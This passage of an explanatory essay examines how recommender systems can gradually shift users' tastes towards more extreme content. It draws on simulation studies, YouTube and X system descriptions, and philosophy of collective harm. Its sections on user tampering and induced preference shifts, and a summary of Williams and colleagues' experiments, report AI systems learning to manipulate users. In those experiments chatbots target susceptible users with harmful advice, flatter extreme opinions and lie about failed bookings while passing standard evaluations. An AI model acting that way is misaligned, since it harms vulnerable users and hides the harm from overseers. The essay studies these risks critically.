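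In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025) showed 2,622 Germans and Americans eight invented posts each, many of them hateful, and asked them about free speech and some extreme opinions either before or after seeing them. In this experiment, the posts desensitised people but also made them less tolerant of extreme views and less supportive of an uncensored internet. Participants had to judge the posts as a moderator would, which may have made them warier than they would be when scrolling through a feed.

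Brain imaging has not settled the question. *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms of the ability to understand* (Pluta, Mazurek and colleagues, 2023) reports brain scans of 30 Polish adults, taken while they read stories about people in pain. Half of them had read hateful comments about Arabs and Muslims. The comments weakened the response in a brain region involved in taking another person's perspective, whether the person in pain was Arab or Polish. This looks more like general numbness than contempt for an outgroup. The study was also very small, with fifteen people in each group.

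Repeated exposure to violence may not always numb people. In *Neuroimaging and behavioral evidence that violent video games exert no negative effect*, Lengersdorff, Wagner and colleagues (2023) tested men with little gaming experience. As Roy and Coll (2024) explain in *Exploring the impact of violence in video games*, playing a violent game for a few weeks did not change how the men reacted to other people's pain, either in brain scans or in their behaviour. Shooting at characters in a game is different from reading insults about real people, but the result counts against a general rule that repetition numbs people.

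### What the published models assume

The results of models of this loop depend heavily on which items the recommender can choose from. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi and colleagues, 2018) models one user who reads news on a single issue. Every article takes one of two opposing positions, and the user prefers articles that match their own opinion. In this model, personalised recommendations made the user's opinion more extreme. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang and colleagues, 2019) gives more general conditions under which a user's interests become extreme.

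Every article in Rossi's model sits at one end of the scale or the other, so the nearest article the user agrees with is always more extreme than the user, even though the user has no special taste for intense articles. A catalogue with nothing in the middle has the same effect as a positive δ. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a similar process, in which users who start above the midpoint of a scale from 0 to 1 move steadily to 1 and those who start below it move to 0. Occasionally showing them something that differs from their opinion stops the steady drift.

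*The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) allows items to take any position and assumes that people respond best to items that match their own opinion (δ = 0 in the terms used above). Each person is also pulled back towards their initial opinion. The recommender tries items at random and repeats whichever has had the best response, so users drift towards whatever it happened to find. In one simulation, 5,000 users had opinions spread evenly between 0 and 2, while the recommended items clustered around 0. Most users moved towards 0. The supply of content determined the direction of the change, and in this case moderate items made most users more moderate.

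They also show that a population can look unchanged even when its members have moved a long way. Suppose the items are spread out in the same way as people's opinions, and each person sees one randomly chosen item over and over. If the pull back is very weak, each person ends up near their own item, so the spread of opinions is the same as at the start, but people have typically moved by about 1.4 standard deviations. Surveys of the whole population would detect no change, because the moves in different directions cancel out.

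### Converging on what you watch

*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) represents a person's tastes as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, rather than as a position on a single scale. The dimensions might stand for genres or themes. Each item is another arrow of the same length. The closer the two arrows are in direction, the more the person likes the item. Liking runs from 1 for a perfect match, through 0 for indifference, to −1 for the strongest dislike.

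People's tastes turn towards items they like and away from items they dislike, in proportion to how strongly they react. If p stands for the person's tastes and q for the item, the rule is:

new p = p + η × (liking) × q, scaled back to the original length

The number η (eta) sets how impressionable the person is. Suppose η is 0.1, a value invented for illustration, and the system keeps showing an item that the person half likes, at 0.5. After ten showings their liking has risen to 0.83, and after thirty it is above 0.99.

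A recommender in this model needs little information about its users. If it keeps showing a person an item they like even slightly, their tastes will change to fit the item until it gets nearly the top response. Always choosing the best match from the start does better, but only by a fixed total amount that soon becomes trivial. A system that planned ahead could exploit this deliberately, while one that considered only the next response would keep making better guesses without such a plan.

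In Dean and Morgenstern's model, personal recommendations make people's tastes converge on the items they consume, rather than splitting people into two hostile camps. Earlier models with the same rule for changing tastes did produce two poles, but in those models everyone saw the same content. If there are fewer items than people, many who started with slightly different tastes end up with the same ones, a loss of variety that Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse". This is closer to a rabbit hole than to a radicalisation pathway, because nothing in the model makes one item more extreme than another.

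In theory, a recommender could leave people's tastes roughly where they were if its catalogue is varied enough. It would pick at random from items that lie on different sides of a person's tastes, with the probabilities set so that the pulls cancel out. Repeatedly showing the closest available item does not work, because the person still turns towards it. The proof that this random selection works assumes that each item influences people less than earlier ones did, and the system has to know what the person's tastes were at the start.

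### Five hundred simulated users

*Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) comes closest to imitating a feed like TikTok's. It simulated 500 users over 1,000 recommendations each, with opinions on a scale from −1 to 1. Users could like an item, dislike it or do neither, and their viewing times varied. The recommender scored items on the user's past likes and viewing time and on the item's overall popularity. After each item, the user's new opinion was a mixture of the item's position, their current opinion and their starting opinion, which had a weight of 10 percent.

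When most users started near the middle, the population became more extreme as the recommender stuck more strictly to the highest-scoring items. Davidson and Ye measure radicalisation as the average squared opinion, which rose by 69 percent at the strict end of the range. Squaring makes the change look larger, as the typical distance from the centre rose only from about 0.38 to 0.49 on a scale that ends at 1. A population that started divided became slightly less extreme.

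The range of available items mattered even more. When the only items were at −1 and 1, users moved strongly to the two ends, as in Rossi's model, and engagement was very high. When a single neutral item was added, it went viral and most users gathered around the middle instead. With eleven or more positions and a less strict recommender, users mostly found items close to their existing views and stayed where they were.

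When the recommender gave more weight to an item's general popularity than to the user's own history, radicalisation fell. One item usually went viral, most often a neutral or nearly neutral one, as harmless jokes and memes often do in reality. But the model treats all users as one audience. Davidson and Ye acknowledge that different items might go viral in different groups if the recommender used popularity among similar users, as many real systems do.

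Some of these results follow closely from the assumptions. Under the formula for viewing time, users who lean to one side watch longest when an item is at the extreme of that side, while everyone watches exactly half of a neutral item. A preference for more intense content is therefore partly built in, although likes are most common when an item matches the user's opinion. Davidson and Ye list the treatment of neutral content as a limitation. Opinions also change implausibly fast. A user who watches half of the first item moves 45 percent of the way towards its position, whereas the user in the simple model above moves 1 percent. The simulations are useful for comparing recommenders, but they cannot show how long a real person would take to change.

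### What would stop the drift

The simple model fails if δ is close to zero. With δ at 0.02 instead of 0.2, even the user with the weakest pull in the table stops at 3. If δ is negative, the same loop leads people towards calmer content. The value of δ probably differs between topics, as the contrast between vaccines and American politics in Pecher and colleagues' TikTok audit suggests.

A strong pull back towards a person's initial opinions would also stop the drift. The idea that people stay attached to those opinions comes from a long-established model of social influence, which Davidson and Ye describe as one of the few with extensive empirical support. Boredom may also help, since Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people quickly tire of recommendations that are too similar. This would weaken the loop when the feed was at its narrowest.

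Real feeds also mix subjects. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) analysed the viewing histories of TikTok users, grouping videos by content. On any given day, people's viewing was concentrated in a few groups, but those groups kept changing. Over six months, users spent only 22 percent of their viewing time in their top five groups, and this share did not grow.

Suppose that only one item in five concerns the subject on which the user is drifting, while the pull back continues during the other four. The average push per item falls to a fifth, and the user who would have passed 8 stops at 4. However, rotating subjects is only a partial safeguard. Someone could move from angry videos about immigration to angry videos about feminism, and the intensity would keep rising.

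Finally, the available items limit how far recommendations can lead a user. If the most intense item is at 5, the user with the weakest pull climbs as before until the gap to that item starts to shrink, then settles at about 4.9. A platform could create this limit by removing the most intense items or never recommending them. It could also change which items lead to which. The limit fails if creators find new ways to make intense content that the platform will still recommend.

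## Can a system steer people without understanding where it leads them?

The recommender in the simple model always found the item slightly more intense than what the user was used to. A real system could do the same without any measure of intensity. It only needs to predict fairly well what the user will respond to next, which it can do from records of who watched what.

### What the numbers stand for

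Many recommenders, like X's search for candidate posts, turn each user and each item into a list of numbers, called a *vector*. To estimate how much a user will like an item, the software multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. For a user with the vector (0.9, 0.2), a video at (0.8, 0.1) scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, and a video at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27. Dean and Morgenstern, who use this sum in their model of changing tastes, describe it as standard in the field.

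Software sets these numbers. In one common method, it adjusts them until the sums match the recorded ratings or viewing times of many users as closely as possible. An entry may correspond to something recognisable, such as comedy or left-wing politics, but the training doesn't require this and nobody labels the entries. The system has no variable for ideology or harm, although its numbers may contain plenty of information about a viewer's politics.

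*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a YouTube system that applies this idea to millions of videos. A neural network updates the user's vector after each video, and the software searches for the videos whose vectors best fit the new one.

Two channels tend to get similar vectors when the same people watch both. In an invented example, loosely based on Caleb Cain's route, a self-help show has 10,000 viewers, an anti-feminist commentator has 2,500, a white nationalist has 400 and a cookery channel has 10,000. A simple measure of similarity divides the number of viewers two channels share by the square root of the product of their audience sizes. It runs from 0 for no shared viewers to 1 for identical audiences.

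| Pair of channels | Shared viewers | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Self-help and anti-feminist | 1,500 | 0.30 |
| Anti-feminist and white nationalist | 300 | 0.30 |
| Self-help and white nationalist | 100 | 0.05 |
| Self-help and cookery | 500 | 0.05 |

By this measure, the white nationalist is as far from the self-help show as the cookery channel is. But the commentator is close to both the self-help show and the white nationalist, so a viewer who moves from self-help to the commentator is now close to white nationalism. The calculation used only viewer counts. Researchers have measured how much real YouTube audiences overlap, and their results come later.

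Earlier recommendations may have caused some of the overlap. Chen and colleagues point out that a system trained on old logs tends to repeat whatever earlier versions recommended heavily. When they corrected for this in a live test, the share of recommendations from outside the most-recommended videos nearly tripled. Without such a correction, a link that an old version of the software created between two channels could persist and look like a shared taste.

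The records also leave out people's reasons for clicking. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes two hypothetical students who click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicks because she is interested in politics, and Bob clicks because his friends appear in the photos. The system's records of them are identical, so it recommends an article on federal politics to both.

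### Side effect, incentive or aim

A myopic recommender, like the one in the simple model, can change people as a side effect, but it is not rewarded for changing them.

A long-horizon recommender can gain from changing people, because its training adds up their responses over many steps. Engineers usually build such systems with *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries actions and shifts towards those that lead to more reward. Suppose a user clicks on 30 percent of calm items and 10 percent of hostile ones, but would click on half of all hostile items after seeing 20 of them. Over 100 items, a calm feed gets 30 clicks. A hostile feed gets 42, with 2 from the first 20 items and 40 from the other 80. A myopic recommender would never start showing the hostile items, because each of the first 20 is less likely to get a click than a calm one. A recommender trained on the total could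 learn to show them, even if nothing in it represented hostility or a change of mind. The total would have to cover more than 40 items, though, for the hostile feed to come out ahead.

A third kind of system would contain a model of how people change and use it to move them towards a chosen result. This is closest to what people usually mean by manipulation, and a propagandist might want such a system. The recommenders that YouTube and X have described instead choose items for engagement and have no target for what users should come to believe.

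The distinction affects the remedy. Removing the reward for changing people's tastes does not make a system protect those tastes. The system can still change them by accident, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike note in a study of how such rewards arise.

### Making users easier to predict

A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by making better predictions or by changing its audience so that their clicks are easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when a system starts changing its audience. They call an incentive *hidden* if changing the audience would improve the system's score but the training method keeps the system from learning to do it.

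Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service with several types of user. Whenever the recommender put an article at the top for one type of user, that type became more interested in similar articles. Users who disliked the top article came back less often. The recommender was a small neural network trained only to predict the next click. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained 20 copies of the network side by side and regularly replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate.

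With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Better predictions might explain some of this, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Those trained with the outer loop caused more change when accuracy was above 60 percent, but less when it was below. This is probably because the selection favoured copies whose past choices had made their users predictable, although each copy was still learning to predict only the next click.

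A much simpler test gave a similar result. In a game, one option always gave half a point more immediately but took away a full point on the next turn. Basic learning programs that ignored the future took the immediate half point, as intended. Adding an outer loop with many copies often led them to give it up to avoid the later loss. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, also gave up the half point in three of five runs without an outer loop, even though its weight on future rewards was set to zero. That setting therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will ignore later rewards. Krueger and colleagues tried moving the copies between separate environments so that none could benefit from its own earlier choices. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

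Platforms run something like an outer loop when they test several versions of a recommender on live users and keep the one that people use most. A version that got more use by making its users more predictable could win such a test without anyone intending it. However, Krueger and colleagues did not study this, and a test lasting a few days gives people little time to change.

### Provoking users in order to please them

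Kasirzadeh and Evans studied a system whose training explicitly rewards later engagement. They call it *user tampering* when a system changes a user's opinions to increase later engagement. To detect it, they compare the system with one trained the same way in a world where recommendations don't affect people's preferences. If the two would ever make different recommendations in the same situation, the real system is exploiting its influence. The definition does not require the system to understand anything.

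In their simulation, a recommender showed each user 30 political articles, choosing each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A "moderate left" user started with a 30 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article, 25 percent for a centrist one and 10 percent for a right-wing one. Seeing articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's, up to a limit of 75 percent. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on field research in which exposure to opposing views hardened people's own. For each user, the recommender kept six numbers, the counts of articles shown and clicked from each source.

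That was enough for it to learn a strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the articles identifying their side. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and in the second half it switched to left-wing ones, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not steer the centrist, because the simulation gave it no way to polarise centrists. It also used the strategy on types of user it had not been trained on.

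The gain was small, however. A crude rule that picked ten articles at random and then stuck with whichever source had done best earned a similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly produced the manipulative strategy when a largely harmless one was about as good. The small gain also suggests that a platform would lose little by forbidding the strategy, at least in this simulation. The strategy also differs from the radicalisation pathway that Tufekci described, in which recommendations lead people through increasingly intense items from their own side. The simulated recommender hardened people by showing them items from their opponents and then switched abruptly.

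### Putting a price on changing people

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose predicting a recommender's *induced preference shifts*, the changes it would cause in what users want, before releasing it. Their method trains a model on logs of past recommendations and choices, then uses it to simulate how users' tastes would develop under a new recommender.

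This still leaves the problem of deciding which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues compare users' tastes with two reference points. One is the tastes they had at the start, and the other is the tastes they would have developed if a system had shown them items at random. The recommender then maximises a sum of three terms:

value = engagement by current tastes + ν₁ × engagement by original tastes + ν₂ × engagement by tastes under random recommendations

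The weights ν₁ and ν₂ (nu) set how much the reference points count. If both are zero, only current tastes matter, and a system could completely overwrite a person's tastes and still look successful.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users who all started with similar tastes. Certain other tastes made users' choices more predictable, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving people towards them. With equal weight on all three terms in the penalised version, the totals came out like this:

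| Recommender | By current tastes | By original tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31 percent more engagement than the myopic one by recommending items that users would have valued at about zero under their original tastes. The myopic recommender moved people in the same direction, but less far. Adding the penalty kept users much closer to where they started. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting loss of engagement slight, but it is 30 percent compared with the long-horizon recommender without the penalty, which would be a large loss for any advertising business. Compared with the myopic recommender, the loss is about 8 percent.

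Random recommendations are also a doubtful standard for how tastes would develop naturally. A random feed reflects whatever creators upload, so if most of it is hostile, a drift towards hostility will count as natural. The penalty can also discourage changes that people would welcome, such as coming to love jazz. Carroll and colleagues accept that it will sometimes count against harmless systems.

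These results all come from simulations whose designers decided how people's tastes would change. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which manipulating people would improve a long-horizon system's results, and Kasirzadeh and Evans built a way to polarise people into theirs. The simulations show that a system can find such opportunities through ordinary training where they exist, but not how often they arise with real people or how much a platform would gain from using them.

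### Planning ahead on YouTube

YouTube has used long-horizon training on real people. Chen and colleagues describe a system trained with REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. It is one of many programs that suggest videos to a separate ranking model. The training credits each video a user clicks with the rewards that follow over the next 4 to 10 hours. In one live test, adjusting the training to account for YouTube recommending several videos at once raised viewing time by 0.85 percent.

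A ten-hour window is too short to reward slow drift. In the simple model, someone who watches 50 items a day moves by a tenth of a point in a day, so hardly any of the benefit would come within the window. But the window is long enough to reward changes that take effect within an evening. If a provocative video leaves people wanting to see the rest of a quarrel, the system will credit that video with the viewing that follows.

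The training also uses a simplification that probably makes elaborate strategies harder to learn. Its logs come from older recommenders, so engineers have to correct for what a new one would do differently. To keep the estimates stable, they correct for the current recommendation but ignore how the new system would change later ones. This would make it difficult to find a strategy like the one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, in which early recommendations are useful only if the right ones follow. Engineers are working on this limitation, and *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) uses a correction that covers several steps.

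Google's researchers have also tested a recommender that plans further ahead. In *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) observed that most recommenders in practical use, including YouTube's home page at the time, focused largely on users' immediate responses. For three weeks, they gave a small share of YouTube's users a version that ranked videos partly by expected engagement over a number of days. Those users had longer sessions than users of the normal version. This shows that planning ahead can increase engagement, but not whether the system got better at satisfying people's tastes or changed them into tastes that are easier to satisfy, since either would have this effect.

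### Systems that can read

None of the recommenders described so far needs to process the meaning of an item. Language models can do this, and X's ranking model is adapted from one, xAI's Grok-1, according to xAI's *x-algorithm*, the description that accompanies X's published code. The two models share a *transformer*, a type of neural network that is good at finding patterns in sequences. But X's model applies it to a user's past engagement rather than to words, as the marketing news site PPC Land explains. So calling the model "Grok-based" doesn't mean that it judges what a post says.

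The change has also made the system harder to inspect. In Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the researcher Gregor Wiedemann calls the newer code less transparent than one might assume. Earlier versions openly showed a preference for Elon Musk's posts, whereas a transformer now selects what people see. X's later release, in August 2026, was ten to fifteen times as large as the previous one, according to PCWPlus' *Most már megnézheted, hogy az X algoritmusa visszafogta-e a posztjaidat*. But a transformer stores what it has learned as numbers, which nobody can read as they would read a rule.

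In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what can happen when a system that does process language learns from users' approval. They trained chatbots rather than recommenders, but the reward was similar to a like. They repeatedly had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with safety training, talk to simulated users and trained it on the conversations that got a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Within a few rounds, the model was giving harmful answers. In conversations about politics, it learned to agree strongly with the user's opinions, however extreme.

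In the next experiment, the chatbot acted as a therapist. Only 2 percent of its users gave a thumbs up when it encouraged something harmful, such as drug use or violence, and the rest rewarded good advice. The chatbot learned to recognise the 2 percent from their background information and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them, while giving everyone else proper advice. It did this even when the background information didn't explicitly describe a user as gullible.

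This chatbot scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. As in the simple model, a large effect on a few people hardly showed in the overall results. The harm was even harder to find here because the chatbot behaved badly only with a certain kind of user.

Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety training improved the chatbot's test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in a booking service the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began to talk users out of travelling.

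Williams and colleagues used simulated users in conversations of only one or two turns. When they tried training over as many as ten steps, the process became unstable and the chatbots did not become much more harmful. The experiments therefore show a system finding susceptible people, but not slowly making people susceptible. Williams and colleagues also cite some evidence from real people, a study by Wen and others from the same year in which models trained on human feedback learned to convince evaluators that wrong answers were right.

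### Reading an item and seeing a path

A language model could probably rate how hostile a video is much more accurately than a system using only a list of numbers based on the video's audience. But each rating describes only one item. To detect a pathway, a system would need a record of what one person saw over months, ratings of all those items on the same scale, and an estimate of where the person would have gone without the recommendations. That estimate is the hardest to get, which is why Carroll and colleagues had to resort to random recommendations.

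X's model uses part of the path, the user's past responses, but only to predict their next ones. If someone has been liking steadily angrier posts, that trend helps predict which post they will like next, and nothing in the score penalizes the trend itself.

Recognising harm does not prevent it if the harmful behaviour is rewarded. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, other language models could usually tell that the therapy and political answers were harmful, but the trained chatbots gave them anyway. Having the chatbots write out their reasoning first almost never stopped them, and they nearly always justified the advice as being for the user's own good. Written reasoning does not reliably show how a model reaches its answer, so it is hard to tell whether the chatbots were in any sense deceiving themselves.

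A platform could combine a language model's ratings with a penalty like the one Carroll and colleagues propose. Its system would then represent the path, at least roughly, and could hold back when a user was moving fast towards hostile material. Someone who wanted to change people's views could use the same estimates. In Carroll and colleagues' formula, making ν₁ negative would reward the system for moving users away from their original tastes.

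## Why does no single step look harmful?

A recommendation in effect has to pass four checks. Only one, the comparison with the platform's rules, is meant to protect people. The other three are by-products of how recommenders work and how companies test them, but passing each one still gives people a reason to think the step was fine.

Moderators and their software look for items that break the rules. An item just inside the rules passes, though the platform may show it to fewer people. *Evaluating recommender systems* (Pattrn Analytics & Intelligence, 2023), a report for the British regulator Ofcom, describes a common measure called the *violative view rate*, which is the estimated percentage of views that go to content that breaks the rules. Viewing an item that breaks no rule doesn't raise this rate, however many similar items the same person has already seen.

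The item also resembles what the user has just chosen. Recommenders select items whose vectors are close to the user's, so a very different item would rarely reach the top of the list. An observer would see one more video of a familiar kind.

The user then accepts the item, by watching it or at least by not tapping "not interested", and the service logs a success. The response is weak evidence of consent, since people do not always want what they engage with, as the Twitter audit suggested. An outsider may still take it for consent.

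Finally, the ranking has passed a product test. Before changing its formula, a company can run an *A/B test*, giving the new version to a random share of users while the rest keep the old one. If people with the new version watch more over the next few weeks, the company has grounds to adopt it. Such tests can also measure exposure to harmful content, as Pattrn points out, but only if the company decides to count it. Approval then covers every recommendation the new formula makes, including those made long after the test ends.

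### Three thousand passes

We can apply the rule check and the resemblance check to the invented user from earlier, who moved from 2 to 8 on the ten-point intensity scale. Suppose the platform removes everything above 9, and an item passes the resemblance check if it is no more than 0.2 above what the user is used to. As before, watching an item moves the user by 0.002.

| Item | User's level | Item's level | Gap to the user | Room below the removal line | Distance from the start |
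|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 6.8 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| 2,000 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 3,000 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 6.2 |

All 3,000 items pass both checks. None comes within 0.8 of the removal line, so this user's violative view rate is zero, and consecutive items differ by only 0.002. Yet the last item is 6.2 points above where the user began, 31 times the gap the resemblance check allows.

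Stricter versions of the same checks do little. With a similarity limit of 0.1, the change would take 6,000 items instead of 3,000. Moving the removal line down to 8 would catch only the last 99 items. However small the limit on each step, enough steps can cover any distance. A ban on items more than two points above the user's starting level would work better, stopping the sequence at item 902, on the nineteenth day. But the platform would have to record the starting level and compare later items with it.

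The other two checks would not help either. In the model, users respond best to items at this exact distance, so the user accepts them all. A product test might last three weeks, as Google's YouTube trial of a recommender that planned ahead did. By then the user would have watched 1,050 items and reached 4.1, and the company would see viewing increase.

Real sequences are less smooth than this example, and a jump like the one Tufekci described would have failed the resemblance check. The example proves that a large change can get past these checks, but it doesn't show how common such changes are.

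### Who is in charge of the sequence?

Platforms tend to divide the work. Ranking engineers predict how viewers will respond, moderators decide whether single items break the rules, and creators decide what to make. Creators can see how their own videos perform, but not what a particular viewer watched before or afterwards.

If a user ends up at 8, each of these people can reasonably defend their part. The engineers ranked only what moderation had let through. The moderators never saw a video that broke a rule. A creator may have supplied one video out of 3,000, and whoever approved the ranking can cite the test.

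Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, calls this the *problem of many hands*. So many people contribute to what a large organisation does that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is responsible for the result. Thompson (1980) wrote about government officials, and *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) discusses oil spills, bank failures and the attacks of 11 September. On his account, people are responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

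He rejects two common excuses that people at a platform might use. One is that somebody else would have done the same. If that excuses one person, it excuses each of the others, and then nobody is responsible. The other is ignorance, which excuses people only if they weren't negligent. Executives can be responsible for a mistake they didn't foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. After 2018 it would be hard for an executive at YouTube to say that the possibility of drift had never come up, though they could still doubt that it was happening.

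Thompson thinks the harm may be far greater than all the individual faults put together. He therefore wants organisations to appoint named overseers who watch for defects in how the organisation works and answer for failing to correct them. The overseers need to be independent and to know the organisation well. These requirements conflict, because people learn most about an organisation by working in it and making friends there. Thompson doesn't discuss platforms, but a platform's overseer would probably need to be someone who can study months of viewing histories and whose pay doesn't depend on viewing time.

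Outsiders rarely know whether anyone at a platform has the job of considering the combined effect of its recommendations. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) reports that TikTok at least recognises a category of permitted videos that may do harm when repeated, so someone there has considered the effect of more than one video.

### The harmless torturers

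Philosophers have argued for decades about whether people can do serious harm through contributions that are each too small to notice. The best-known example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). McMahan's *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (2021) restates it with two groups of a thousand torturers. Each of the Traditional Torturers presses a button that gives one victim a thousand electric shocks at once. One shock would be imperceptible, but a thousand together are agony. Each of the Harmless Torturers instead gives one imperceptible shock to each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer just as much, but each torturer can say that nobody would have felt any difference if he had not taken part.

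Parfit thought that the Harmless Torturers act just as wrongly as the Traditional ones. His preferred explanation was that pain can worsen by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer still causes a great deal of suffering in total. For readers who reject this, he suggested that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Nefsky objects in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* that this does not explain which acts belong to the set. If a torturer's act made no difference to the harm, it is unclear why it should count as part of the cause.

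Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that steps cannot add up to a perceptible harm if none of them makes a perceptible difference. Suppose a machine with a thousand switches sends current through one victim, and someone asks him whether he is in pain before the first switch is turned on and again after each one. With every switch off, he answers no. If no switch makes a perceptible difference, he must give the same answer after each switch as he did before it. But with all thousand on, he is in agony and answers yes. So at least one switch must change how he feels.

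The change may be slight. He might, for example, report mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten. He may even miss the change when he compares two neighbouring levels and notice it only when he compares each with level 0, because level 66 feels the same as level 0 and level 67 does not.

Since nobody knows which switch matters, everyone who flips one risks causing harm. Kagan illustrates this with a butcher who orders another 25 chickens each time he sells 25. Each customer has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the order, so on average each purchase causes one more chicken to suffer.

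According to *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (Venkatesh, 2023), Julia Nefsky replies to Kagan that he treats a paradox as a proof. The paradox is the *sorites*, named after the Greek word for a heap. Adding one grain of sand never turns something that isn't a heap into a heap, so it seems that no number of grains ever could. That is absurd, but few people conclude that one particular grain must make the heap. The boundary of "in pain" may be just as blurred, in which case the contradiction does not show that any single switch makes the victim worse off. *Against the no-difference argument* (Elga, 2023) mentions another challenge, that arguments like Kagan's may rely too heavily on people's reports of what they feel.

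*Making a vague difference* (Gunnemyr, 2024) argues that Nefsky exposes serious weaknesses in Kagan's argument but doesn't show that its conclusion is false. Gunnemyr argues that the best theories of vagueness imply a threshold in every such case, but the victim may not be able to perceive it.

Elga argues against the torturers' excuse without needing to settle any of this. In his example, one lottery gives the victim a random discomfort level from 0 to 999, and a harsher one adds one level to the same draw, for a range of 1 to 1,000. If one extra level never makes him worse off, switching him to the harsher lottery cannot make him worse off, whatever the draw. But the switch is obviously worse for him, because it replaces a one in a thousand chance of no discomfort with a one in a thousand chance of the worst discomfort and leaves all the other chances unchanged. The excuse therefore fails,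 because either one extra level is sometimes worse, or an act can be wrong even though it is guaranteed to leave the victim no worse off.

Nefsky (2023) doesn't think the torturers are innocent either, and argues in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* that an act can make progress towards an outcome without changing which outcome occurs. Gunnemyr (2021) argues similarly in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* that each act brings the harmful outcome closer.

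### How a feed differs from the torture machine

Parfit's preferred explanation probably fits a feed best, because an opinion can change without causing pain. People can easily become a little more contemptuous of immigrants without noticing, whereas unnoticeable pain is a strange idea. Kagan himself allows that harms other than pain might be imperceptible. In the model, each item causes one three-thousandth of the total change.

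Kagan's account works better for events than for attitudes. If one of the 3,000 videos prompts the user to break with an old friend, that video made a clear difference, even though nobody could have identified it in advance. Nefsky's account is more useful for the word "extremist", which has a blurred boundary, like "heap". No single video turns someone into an extremist, but each can be progress towards becoming one.

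The analogy with the Harmless Torturers fails because they are a thousand people who act once each, while a platform chooses all 3,000 items for the same user. The platform is more like a Traditional Torturer, and nobody would excuse him on the grounds that each of his thousand shocks was too weak to feel.

Creators have a better claim to the excuse, because each of them may supply just one video and because most videos have close substitutes. Venkatesh uses the term *pre-emption* for cases where an act makes no difference because someone else would otherwise have done something similar. If the platform had withheld one of the 3,000 videos, the recommender would have shown the runner-up. If the runner-up had been 0.19 above the user's level, compared with 0.2 for the withheld video, the user would have finished only 0.0001 lower.

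Other influences, such as loneliness or angry friends, may push the user in the same direction. McMahan argues that other causes of a harm do not excuse someone who knowingly adds to it. In his example, a torturer gives a small shock to people who are about to suffer 999 equally painful insect bites. McMahan thinks this is just as wrong as giving the shock alongside 999 other torturers.

Order also matters in a feed, whereas the torturers can press their buttons in any order, or all at once, with the same result. The video at 8.2 works on the last day only because of the 2,999 videos before it. So even a perfect description of that video would leave out part of how it affects this user.

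The torturers' victims also have no choice, whereas a user picks what to watch. Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, which White (2017) quotes, is a closer match in this respect. A man agrees to wear a device that passes current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he may advance it by one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it back. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so the money always seems worth taking. If he continues to the last setting, he will have $10 million but be in agony.

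Every week, Quinn's self-torturer may try out the different settings before the dial returns to its place, so he can find out what 1,000 feels like while he is still at 10. Users of a feed get no such preview, although they can turn back, as Cain did. A bigger problem for the comparison is that the self-torturer hates where he has ended up, while someone who has reached 8 may well believe that they have finally learned the truth.

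### An adult following an interest

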